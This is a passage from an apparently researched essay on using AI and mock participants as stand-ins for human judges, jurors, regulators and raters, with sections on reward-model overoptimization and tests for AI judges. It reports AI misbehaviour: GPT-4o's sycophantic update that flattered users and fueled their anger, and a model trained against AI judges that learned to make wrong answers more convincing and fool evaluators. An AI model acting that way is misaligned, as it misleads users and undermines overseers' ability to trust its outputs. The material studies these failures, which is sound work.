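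The model could describe other ways of judging but didn't adopt them when told to. Posner and Saran gave it a well-known legal essay in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about a case, and asked how each would rule on the war crimes appeal. In the version with the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for affirming, it predicted that two would affirm, two would reverse and one would not decide. But when they told it to rule using each philosophy, it affirmed every time. When told to rule as a realist, it explained why the existing rule was good policy.

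Sympathy for the defendant affected the model's decisions only when it played a legal scholar and assessed whether the trial court had been right. Posner and Saran treat this as bringing the model closer to the judges. By their description, however, the model was more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

Newer models were often further from the judges. A model that always followed the precedent would differ from the judges by an average of 58 points, and Gemini 3 Pro, which read the full documents, differed by 58 to 60. GPT-4.1 came within 7 points at one randomness setting. At a lower setting the gap was 25 points and the model tended to do the opposite of what the precedent supported, so a developer who chose GPT-4.1 for its best result would probably be relying on luck.

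One likely reason for these failures is that judges don't write down everything that influences them. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their explanations. A model that learns from published opinions therefore learns what Posner and Saran call the "official story," in which judges simply apply the law. Posner and Saran also suggest that developers may have trained models to respect the law. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they did not train a model on judges' decisions.

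Such training might help where many decisions exist. Posner and Saran cite research by Menezes-Neto and Clementino in which language models predicted the outcomes of Brazilian federal appeals better than human experts did. A court's past decisions can reveal habits that its opinions don't explain, but a single unusual war crimes case offers no such record.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

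A war crimes appeal is not typical work for an American judge. Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case, and Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*. A woman was severely injured while riding in a friend's car, and her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

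The answer depended on where the court was:

- A court in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. This is a rule, which leaves little room for judgment.
- A court in South Dakota had to choose whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. This is a standard, which requires the judge to weigh several factors. Klerman and Spamann took the correct answer to be the state where both people lived at the time.

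They also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas while both people lived in Nebraska or the reverse, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. For example, a party was a paramedic in one portrayal and a drug dealer in another. This made eight versions.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, but the judges did so only 52 percent of the time. The percentages that Posner and Saran report fit these counts of judges who followed the law:

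| Court | Correct law | Plaintiff more sympathetic | Defendant more sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas (cap) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska (no cap) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| South Dakota | Kansas (cap) | 2 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 13 | 9 of 12 |

GPT-5 would therefore have predicted an individual judge's decision correctly 52 percent of the time. Always predicting "no cap", regardless of the legal arguments, would have been correct 69 percent of the time. That is close to the best possible result, because predicting the majority's verdict in each version would have been correct only 72 percent of the time.

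GPT-4.1 followed the law in 50 percent of its runs, almost the same rate as the judges, but that average is misleading. The model always chose the state where both people lived, which was correct in every South Dakota version and wrong in every Wyoming one. Its choices would have matched those of only 41 percent of the judges. Other models fell in between. Llama 4 Maverick followed the law 75 percent of the time and avoided the cap somewhat as the judges did.

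### Error or discretion?

Klerman and Spamann call every departure from the law an error, but Posner and Saran doubt that this is fair to the judges in South Dakota. The standard requires judges to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred as well as where the parties lived, and the materials included arguments for departing from the law of the shared home state. One judge applied Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, and considered the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. A lawyer might disagree with that conclusion, but the judge reached it by legal reasoning, not by mistake.

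In the experiment, the law required 46 percent of the judges to cap damages, but only 31 percent did. Some judges made mistakes, most often about where the plaintiff had lived at the time of the accident. Others may have wanted her to receive full compensation. Posner and Saran point out that 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps on such damages.

Posner and Saran also suggest that a standard makes it easier for judges to justify avoiding the cap. The share of judges who applied the cap was 17 points below the legally correct share in South Dakota and 8 points below in Wyoming. This is very weak evidence, because 8 points in Wyoming is one judge out of 13. About 31 percent of judges applied the cap in each state.

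The experiment found little sign that sympathy affected the judges' decisions. Ten of 30 judges applied the cap when the defendant was more sympathetic, and 9 of 31 did so when the plaintiff was. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The two experiments also used different kinds of cases, so their results may not conflict.

A lawyer who only wants to predict the judges' rulings does not need to know whether the judges were wrong, but someone who wants an AI system to decide cases has to settle that question first. Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o cannot be a better judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, and nobody thinks students are better judges. That argument is not convincing, because a student may apply a clear precedent as faithfully as any judge and still be much worse at the rest of a judge's work.

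Bail decisions are an easier case because part of the answer can be checked. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. According to Posner and Saran, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model predicted the risk of flight better than the judges did and could have reduced jailing by 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The model would poorly predict which defendants the judges would jail, because it leaves out some of their reasons.

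The judges in both experiments were themselves mock reviewers. They worked alone, for an hour or less, and nobody went to prison or lost money because of their decisions. A judge deciding a real case has clerks and more time, and an appeals judge also has colleagues to persuade. A surrogate that perfectly matched the judges in these experiments might still mispredict a real court's decisions.

### Mock jurors

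Jurors are harder to study than judges because the law often keeps their deliberations secret. In England and Wales, researchers cannot ask jurors what they argued about in the jury room. Most jury research therefore relies on mock jurors, who are often students. In *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* (Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo, 2025), for example, 484 Canadian undergraduates read a transcript of a mock rape trial for course credit. Their average age was 20, and 74 percent were women.

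Using students as mock jurors may be less of a problem than this suggests. A meta-analysis by Bornstein and colleagues found little difference between the verdicts of student and community mock jurors. But individual studies vary, and *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* (Willmott and Woodhams, 2025) cites some in which students were more lenient than other people and some in which they were more punitive. In a mock hearing about whether to detain a sex offender considered dangerous, McCabe and colleagues found that 240 people from a representative sample were more punitive than 138 students and more persuaded by a clinical expert.

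The meta-analysis compares students with community volunteers, and both are surrogates for real jurors. Both groups know that their verdict will not send anyone to prison, and both chose to take part, whereas courts summon jurors. If real stakes make people more reluctant to convict, the two groups could agree perfectly with each other and still convict more often than a real jury.

Better simulations remove some of these differences. Willmott and Woodhams recreated a real rape trial on video, partly filmed in a courtroom, and had 13 juries of 12 deliberate. Participants who more strongly believed rape myths, such as the idea that alcohol is often to blame when a man rapes a woman, were more likely to vote not guilty, both before and after deliberation. But the participants had answered advertisements in a small town and on its university campus. Their average age was 23, although people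 up to 75 were eligible.

A mock jury also lets researchers hear the discussion. *Why the Jury Is, and Should Still be, Out on Rape Deliberation* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2021) describes a Scottish study in which 32 mock juries watched a rape trial. The woman had waited 40 minutes before calling the police. The judge told the juries that there can be good reasons for a delay, but the delay still came up as a concern in 13 of them. In 19, someone suggested that false accusations of rape are common, although research consistently suggests that they are not.

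### The dispute over real jurors

Cheryl Thomas, who directs the Jury Project at University College London, surveyed 771 jurors from 65 juries in four regions just after they had finished serving. Almost everyone she approached took part. A senior English judge had commissioned the research to find out whether judges needed to change how they direct juries in rape cases, according to *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths*, in Irish Legal News. The jurors said whether they agreed, disagreed or were unsure about statements such as "a rape probably didn't happen if the victim has no bruises or marks."

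Thomas reported in 2020 that hardly any jurors believed common myths about rape. She concluded that earlier claims of widespread juror bias were not valid, and that volunteers in mock juries can never replicate the views and decisions of real jurors. If she is right, mock jurors are poor surrogates for real jurors in rape cases, where researchers have used them to argue for reform.

Daly, Smith and colleagues, in *Myths about Myths?*, object that the survey did not ask about verdicts or deliberations, so it cannot show what influenced either. An unknown number of the jurors had served on trials for sexual offenses. People who have just done their legal duty in a courthouse may also give the answers they think a good juror should give.

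People can reject a myth in general and still rely on it in a particular case. Daly and colleagues cite a survey in which 93 percent of police officers agreed that any woman could be raped, but 44 percent said they were unlikely to believe a sex worker who reported a rape. They also think Thomas's numbers are less reassuring than her conclusion. Almost half the jurors expected a woman to be visibly distressed when she testified about being raped, and one in four agreed that it is hard to know whether it was really rape if both people were drunk. Thomas agrees that the belief about distress needs correcting, but argues that the statement about drunkenness has no clearly correct answer.

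Chalmers and colleagues, who have run mock jury studies themselves, add that Thomas used different questions and methods from earlier research. Her results could differ because real jurors differ from volunteers or because she used a different survey. Giving her statements to volunteers too would help separate these explanations.

Thomas's survey is still the better evidence about the attitudes of real jurors, because it largely avoids self-selection, while the mock jury studies are better evidence about how people argue over a particular case. Neither compares the verdicts of real and mock juries on the same trial, so the dispute does not settle how well mock verdicts predict real ones.

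### Lawyers and models in place of a regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, to assess whether they comply before selling them. An assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500, so companies would like a language model to do some of the work. A company that relies on the model's judgment is in effect using it as a surrogate for the authority that could later object.

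To test models on this task, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) collected compliance ratings of 120 excerpts from technical documentation. The documentation was fictional because companies rarely publish their own. GPT-4.1-mini generated descriptions of AI systems for eight uses, plans for how some of them would violate one of five articles of the Act, and the excerpts themselves. Six people with legal training rated the excerpts, three per excerpt, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

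The raters agreed moderately, with an alpha of 0.651. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually harsh rater and one unusually lenient one, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. One excerpt about a credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5. A company would therefore need to know both what the law says and how strict its regulator is.

Ten language models rated the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed best with the experts, with a weighted kappa of 0.863 against their median score. It came within one point of that score on all but 7 excerpts. As with the empathy ratings, though, the median of three experts is easier to match than a single expert's score. Some models were much too lenient. o3-mini scored 54.2 percent of excerpts higher than the experts did and only 1.7 percent lower. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient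 but agreed less with the experts on every other measure.

The experts considered most of the excerpts plausible, but a model may spot a violation that another model planned more easily than one a company overlooked or hid. Regulators can also examine source code, interview staff and ask further questions, none of which is possible with a short excerpt.

The experts are also surrogates. The group included law students and recent graduates as well as qualified lawyers, and none of them spoke for an authority. When they gave their ratings, no court had interpreted the Act and its technical standards were unfinished. Agreement with them shows that a model's reading of the Act is similar to that of legally trained people, but the authorities may come to read it differently.

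*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) presents a second benchmark, with 110 questions about the AI Act. Experts at a regulatory consultancy wrote model answers and the criteria for a correct answer, and GPT-5.4 judged whether AI assistants' answers met those criteria. This benchmark is one step further removed from the regulator than the first, because an AI judge stands in for the consultants, who stand in for the regulator. The questions cover the law as it stood on May 1, 2026. Amendments with new prohibitions and deadlines took effect that July, so an answer marked correct may no longer satisfy a regulator.

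Neither benchmark includes decisions by regulators, so neither provides direct evidence of how well a lawyer or a model can predict them. A high score on either does not mean that a regulator would approve.

Drug regulation allows a more direct comparison. Before deciding whether to approve a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to vote on questions about it. Both the vote and the decision are usually public. But the FDA considers the vote when it decides, so agreement between the two would overstate how well a panel could predict the decision if the agency hadn't seen its vote. Reviewers' scores at a conference have the same problem, because the chairs see them before deciding.

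The committee may also vote on a different question from the one that determines approval, so a surrogate that predicts its vote perfectly can still be wrong about the approval. In November 2020, a committee found too little evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab slowed patients' decline. Seven months later the FDA approved it through a faster procedure because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA had not asked the committee about approval on that basis.

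## What happens when a system is optimized against a surrogate?

Tests of a surrogate usually use a fixed set of outputs. When a developer uses the surrogate to improve a system, the system's new outputs contain more of whatever the surrogate overrates. The same thing happens when authors revise papers to score higher with AI reviewers. A surrogate can therefore predict overseers' judgments well on ordinary outputs but badly on the outputs it was used to select.

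Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three ways to optimize a language model: training it, generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, and revising the prompt. Even revising the prompt can raise the score without improving performance on the task. In one deployed system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

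### A three-output example

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a model can answer a prompt in only three ways, and an answer's true quality is the probability that it is acceptable.

| Output | How often the model gives it | True quality | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
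| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Average quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The surrogate would do well in an ordinary test. Its scores correlate 0.88 with true quality, and when two randomly drawn outputs differ, it scores the better one higher 92 percent of the time. The third output, which it badly overrates, is so rare that a test on 50 random outputs would have a 36 percent chance of missing it.

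The third output has the highest score because 40 percent of the score comes from a feature unrelated to quality. If the developer trains the model to maximize the score, the model will eventually always give the third output, and average quality will fall to 0.4.

Moderate optimization would have helped. Suppose the developer instead uses best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Gans's numbers then give:

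| Outputs drawn | Average surrogate score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| No limit | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Quality rises at first because selection removes the second output. It falls later because a larger sample is more likely to contain the third output. The surrogate's score rises the whole time, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline. Researchers call this pattern overoptimization.

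An error that is the same for every output, like the strict exam marker's three points, is harmless here because it does not change which output scores highest.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Paying people to judge so many outputs would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from the large one. They optimized language models against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one.

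To measure how far optimization had moved a model, they used the KL divergence, d, between its original and new output probabilities:

d = Σ new probability × log(new probability / original probability)

It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.19 for the better of two outputs and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The gain in true score followed these curves (Gao and colleagues write them with d as the square root of the divergence):

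- **Best-of-n selection:** gain = α√d − βd
- **Reinforcement learning:** gain = √d × (α − β log √d)

The constant α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly the surrogate's errors reduce quality as d grows. Both depend on the surrogate. With best-of-n selection, the gain peaks when √d reaches α/(2β) and falls to zero when √d reaches twice that value. The team chose this formula using data from selection among up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

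Larger surrogates and more training data raised the peak and reduced the later decline. Surrogates of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger language models gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in these curves mainly to outputs unlike those in the surrogate's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the surrogate may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the surrogate's scores cannot fully explain the decline. Regression to the mean makes high-scoring outputs less good than their scores suggest, but under ordinary assumptions about noise, a higher score still means higher expected quality.

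*Echo-N1* (2025) describes a reward model trained to recognize humanlike conversation without seeing the context. The reward model performed reasonably on its own, but a language model trained against it learned to sound natural and ignore logic. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies.

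Gao and colleagues used a large model as their "true" judge, so their curves show what happens when one model stands in for another and leave out any errors the large model makes in predicting people's judgments. Much of the later research has the same limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but used GPT-4's judgments as the standard. The curves are therefore weak evidence of how far a developer can safely optimize when the target is human judgment.

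### Predicting the gain in human ratings

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) presents PACE, a method for predicting how much optimization against a surrogate will improve real human ratings before the optimization is run. PACE needs a sample of outputs, each with a surrogate score and at least two human ratings.

PACE treats gentle optimization as a reweighting of the existing outputs that makes those with higher surrogate scores more common. If d is again the KL divergence from the starting distribution, then for small d

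human gain ≈ A√d + Bd

This has the same shape as the best-of-n curve, but A and B come from the ratings. Let Z be an output's surrogate score, in standard deviations above or below the average score, and let J be its human rating minus the average rating. With E for the average over all outputs,

A = √2 × E[JZ]

B = E[JZ²] − ⅔ × E[JZ] × E[Z³]

A measures how strongly human ratings rise with the surrogate's scores. It equals √2 times the correlation between the ratings and the scores, times the standard deviation of the ratings. B measures how the gain bends as optimization gets stronger. Its first part is negative if outputs with extreme surrogate scores, high or low, tend to have below-average human ratings. Its second part corrects for a lopsided distribution of surrogate scores. When A is positive and B is negative, the gain starts to level off.

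Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so that A is 0.71, and suppose B is −0.5. At d = 0.1 the predicted gain is

0.71 × √0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17

A developer who looked only at the correlation would expect 0.22, which is more than 25% too high. Two surrogates with the same correlation can also have different values of B, which makes one safer to optimize against than the other.

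Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30 percent of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. In three of the four tests, one human rater served as the surrogate for the others. These are the results at d = 0.1, each in the units of its own rating scale:

| Surrogate and material | Average gain | Average error with A and B | Average error with A alone |
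|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, news summaries | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o, news summaries | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| One rater, translations | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| One rater, stories | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

Adding B clearly helped, except on the stories, where it helped only slightly. Some standard curve-fitting methods did about as well as PACE. The more important finding is that a few hundred repeated ratings can predict the effect of gentle optimization at all.

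However, the optimization has to be very gentle. The main tests stop at a distance of d = 0.1, and picking the better of two outputs usually goes further than that. They also only reweight outputs that people had already rated, without collecting judgments of new ones. One experiment did train a language model, but it used a second reward model in place of human raters. The trained model achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have given at the same distance.

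Gans's three outputs show why the limit matters. For them, A is about 0.19 and B about −0.01. At d = 0.1, the formula correctly predicts a gain of 0.06. Full optimization corresponds to d = 3.9, where the formula would predict a gain of 0.35, bringing average quality to an impossible 1.09. Quality actually falls by 0.34. Choi and colleagues warn against extrapolating in this way. The third output is too rare to affect A or B much, so the two numbers give no sign of the collapse.

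### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model clearly more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user feedback probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

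Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behavior:

- Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good. None of those used for release decisions specifically measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

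OpenAI chose to release the update, which had good metrics, despite a few testers' reservations. It later called this "the wrong call." Two days of monitoring had made the problem clear by Sunday, April 27. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a surrogate, even though they came from real users. A user's reaction to one reply stood in for that user's judgment of ChatGPT over weeks or months, and for OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

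The A/B tests were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the measures in such tests, and it had trained the updated model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users in the moment would do well in both training and the tests. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on the signal that OpenAI had optimized.

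OpenAI gives no figures in its account and calls its diagnosis an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the feedback signal contributed. The company promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Limiting the optimization

A developer can optimize more gently by drawing fewer outputs to choose from, stopping training early, or penalizing movement away from the original model. Gans recommends this as a precaution when the developer can't sort good outputs from bad ones after training. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the true score at any given distance from the original model, although the researchers caution that this may depend on the training settings.

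The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because the surrogate's score keeps rising after quality has peaked. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a guideline from the amount of data behind the surrogate. If M is the number of comparisons used to train it, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, d)

Moving further than about log M therefore brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. Because a logarithm grows slowly, more data adds little room to move. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range the researchers tested, only about doubles log M. The predicted effect of M closely matched their experiments, but these again used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

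Distance is also an imperfect measure of risk. In an example from Wahi, one worthless output makes up half of the total and has the highest surrogate score. Picking the output with the higher surrogate score from each pair then cuts average quality from 0.31 to 0.18, although d is below 0.2. This surrogate would fail an ordinary test, because its scores are negatively correlated with quality. A limit on distance is most useful when the errors are on outputs too rare for an ordinary test to find.

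### Judging the new outputs

Optimization makes those rare outputs common and therefore easier to find. In Gans's example, ten random outputs from the original model have only an 18 percent chance of including the third output. After best-of-20 selection, a third of the outputs are of this kind, and the chance that ten include at least one rises to 98 percent. People who judged those ten would probably notice the problem, and the developer could retrain the surrogate on their judgments.

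Developers can repeat this in rounds, collecting new human judgments and training a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues calculated what their curve for reinforcement learning implies if the same total distance is divided into k rounds. The gain increases by

β × √d × log k

Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The calculation assumes, without testing, that α and β stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern from other research, in which retraining on fresh human feedback slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

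Updating the surrogate without collecting new human judgments costs less. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes adapting the reward model during training to changes in the language model's internal states. This may help the reward model detect when the language model is exploiting a fixed pattern. But the method adds no information about what people think of the new outputs, so mistakes in the original human verdicts could remain.

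New judgments help only if the people giving them can see the fault. More thumbs-up ratings would probably not have fixed GPT-4o, because many users liked the replies that caused the problem. Training can also make faults harder to see. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a study by Zhou in which a model optimized against an AI judge learned to make wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate.

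### Using several surrogates

Averaging several surrogates can help, because when one overrates an output, others may not. Suppose a second surrogate agrees with Gans's on the first two outputs but scores the third at its true quality, 0.4. The third output's average score drops to 0.52, below the first output's 0.62, and full optimization now picks the best output. Averaging doesn't help if the second surrogate rewards the same irrelevant feature as Gans's.

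*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this. If the surrogates' errors cancel out on average, optimizing against the mean of n surrogates approaches the best possible result, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the surrogates share a bias, adding more of them only makes optimization lead more reliably to the result that the bias favors.

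*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports that groups of reward models reduced overoptimization compared with single ones. Groups worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, than when they differed only in the final stage. But some exploits still worked because all the models in a group made similar errors.

The overlap between AI judges is large. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the panel is worth about

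n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth only 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges like these would be worth no more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5, and that using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

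These figures come from fixed sets of outputs, and optimization can make the problem worse by searching for outputs that fool every judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school math problems with several language models as evaluators. The model's accuracy improved at first and later fell, while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. In Zhou's study, the convincing wrong answers could also fool judges from other model families that were not used in training.

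A panel can still provide some warning. When one judge scores an output much higher than the others do, a developer can lower its score or send it to a person. But as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, disagreement reveals only the errors that judges do not share. An output that fools all of them looks like a success. Adding a different kind of evaluator may therefore help more than adding another language model. OpenAI's testers, for example, noticed something that its evaluations and A/B tests had missed.

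## How can a surrogate be tested before it replaces anyone?

Suppose a hospital's senior nurses check a chatbot's replies to patients and block the unsafe ones, and the hospital wants an AI judge to do this instead. The hospital can compare the judge's agreement with the nurses to the nurses' agreement with one another, but it also has to decide how much worse than a nurse the judge may be. Researchers have recently developed statistical tests for this situation, but no test can correct for poorly chosen replies or reviewers, so much of the work comes before the test.

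### Planning the test

The hospital could proceed in six steps:

1. Name the target overseer and the decision at stake. Here these are the hospital's own senior nurses and whether a reply goes out. Crowd raters, or nurses elsewhere, may apply a different standard.
2. Draw a random sample of the replies the judge will face in use. A sample of replies that patients complained about would contain too many bad ones.
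3. Have the judge and at least three nurses assess the same replies with the same instructions, without seeing one another's verdicts. People who review a judge's marks tend to accept some that they would not have given themselves.
4. Measure how well the nurses agree with one another, which determines the noise ceiling. If they hardly agree, the hospital should find out why before it tests anything.
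5. Write down the model, the prompt, the statistical test and the largest acceptable loss before comparing the judge with anyone.
6. Run the test, then repeat it for each important group of nurses, patients or topics. If the hospital will also use the judge to choose between chatbots, it should check that the judge ranks them as the nurses do.

The acceptable loss needs a number because a test can find no difference simply for lack of data. With only 20 replies, an ordinary significance test would probably find no difference between the nurses and a fairly poor judge. A non-inferiority test instead starts from the assumption that the judge is worse than the nurses by at least a fixed margin, which is the acceptable loss. The judge passes only if the data make that assumption implausible, so a judge tested on too few replies will usually fail.

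### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a non-inferiority test that compares the model with one person at a time. With three nurses, Ana, Ben and Chloe, it works like this:

1. Hold out Ana. On each reply, compare her verdict and the model's with those of Ben and Chloe. Whichever matches more of them wins the reply, and equal matches are a tie. For numerical ratings, the one closer to the others wins.
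2. Calculate the share of replies on which the model wins or ties, and the share on which Ana wins or ties.
3. Subtract the tolerated loss from Ana's share. If a paired t-test shows that the model's share is significantly higher than what remains, the model beats Ana.
4. Do the same for Ben and Chloe, and correct the significance levels for having run three tests.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

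Suppose the model wins 12 of 100 replies, Ana wins 18 and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 82 percent and Ana's is 88 percent. With a tolerated loss of 20 points, Ana's share drops to 68 percent, and the model's lead is significant (p = 0.006). With a tolerated loss of 10 points, her share drops to 78 percent, and the model's lead is no longer significant (p = 0.23). If the tolerated loss is large enough, the model can therefore beat Ana even though she agrees better with her colleagues than it does.

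Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 20 points for experts, 15 for other skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers, mainly because experts cost more. This makes the test easiest to pass where mistakes may do the most harm, and a hospital might reasonably want a smaller margin for its nurses. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if researchers justify them. In their data, nearly every model failed with a margin below 5 points and nearly every model passed with one above 30, so anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make almost any model pass or fail.

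They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Success often depended on the criterion. On images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on color features, such as the number of colors, but the models struggled with shape features, such as whether the border was irregular. A judge that applies several criteria therefore needs a separate test for each.

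Because ties count in a model's favor, a model can pass by repeating one verdict if that verdict is very common. In SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by three experts, the experts' majority score for factual consistency was 5 out of 5 in 89 percent of cases. A model that always answered 5 would tie on most summaries and pass. Mistral's small model came close to doing this. Its scores had the lowest correlation with the experts' of the six models, 0.12 across all criteria, but it had the highest average share of wins and ties. Similarly, a judge that approved every reply could pass the hospital's test if unsafe replies were rare. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare verdicts.

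### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test requires researchers to know who gave each verdict, and each person must have judged enough items. Many datasets don't meet these conditions, because crowd workers often label only a few items each or the published data leave out their identities. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, therefore compare panels instead of people. Their test needs at least three human verdicts per item, from anyone in the target group:

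1. Draw items at random from the test set, as many as it contains, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human verdicts at random. This is the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one of the three verdicts, again at random, with the model's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha over all the human panels and over all the mixed panels.
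5. Calculate the margin and the adjusted gap:

   margin = c × (3 / panel size) × (1 − human agreement)

   adjusted gap = mixed-panel agreement − human agreement + margin

6. Repeat the whole process several hundred times and sort the adjusted gaps. The model passes if the value at the 5th percentile is above zero.

The repetition is a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of items. The constant c is the largest proportional rise in disagreement the researchers will accept. Omar and colleagues recommend 0.1, or 10 percent. The factor 3 / panel size is included because one new verdict changes a panel of ten much less than a panel of three.

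Suppose the nurses' alpha is 0.60 and falls to 0.57 when the model replaces one nurse in each panel. Disagreement rises from 0.40 to 0.43, a 7.5 percent increase. The margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the adjusted gap is 0.57 − 0.60 + 0.04 = +0.01. The drop in alpha is within the margin, but the model passes only if the bootstrap's lower bound for the adjusted gap is also above zero.

The hospital's judge would probably fail. On SummEval, where the experts' agreement was also 0.60, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a mixed-panel agreement of 0.58. Its adjusted gap was +0.02, but with 300 summaries the lower bound was −0.02, so it failed. The hospital's judge would fail too if its lower bound were also 0.04 below the estimate. This distance shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so cutting it to 0.01 would take 16 times as many, or nearly 5,000 replies, which makes a judge this close to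 the margin expensive to approve.

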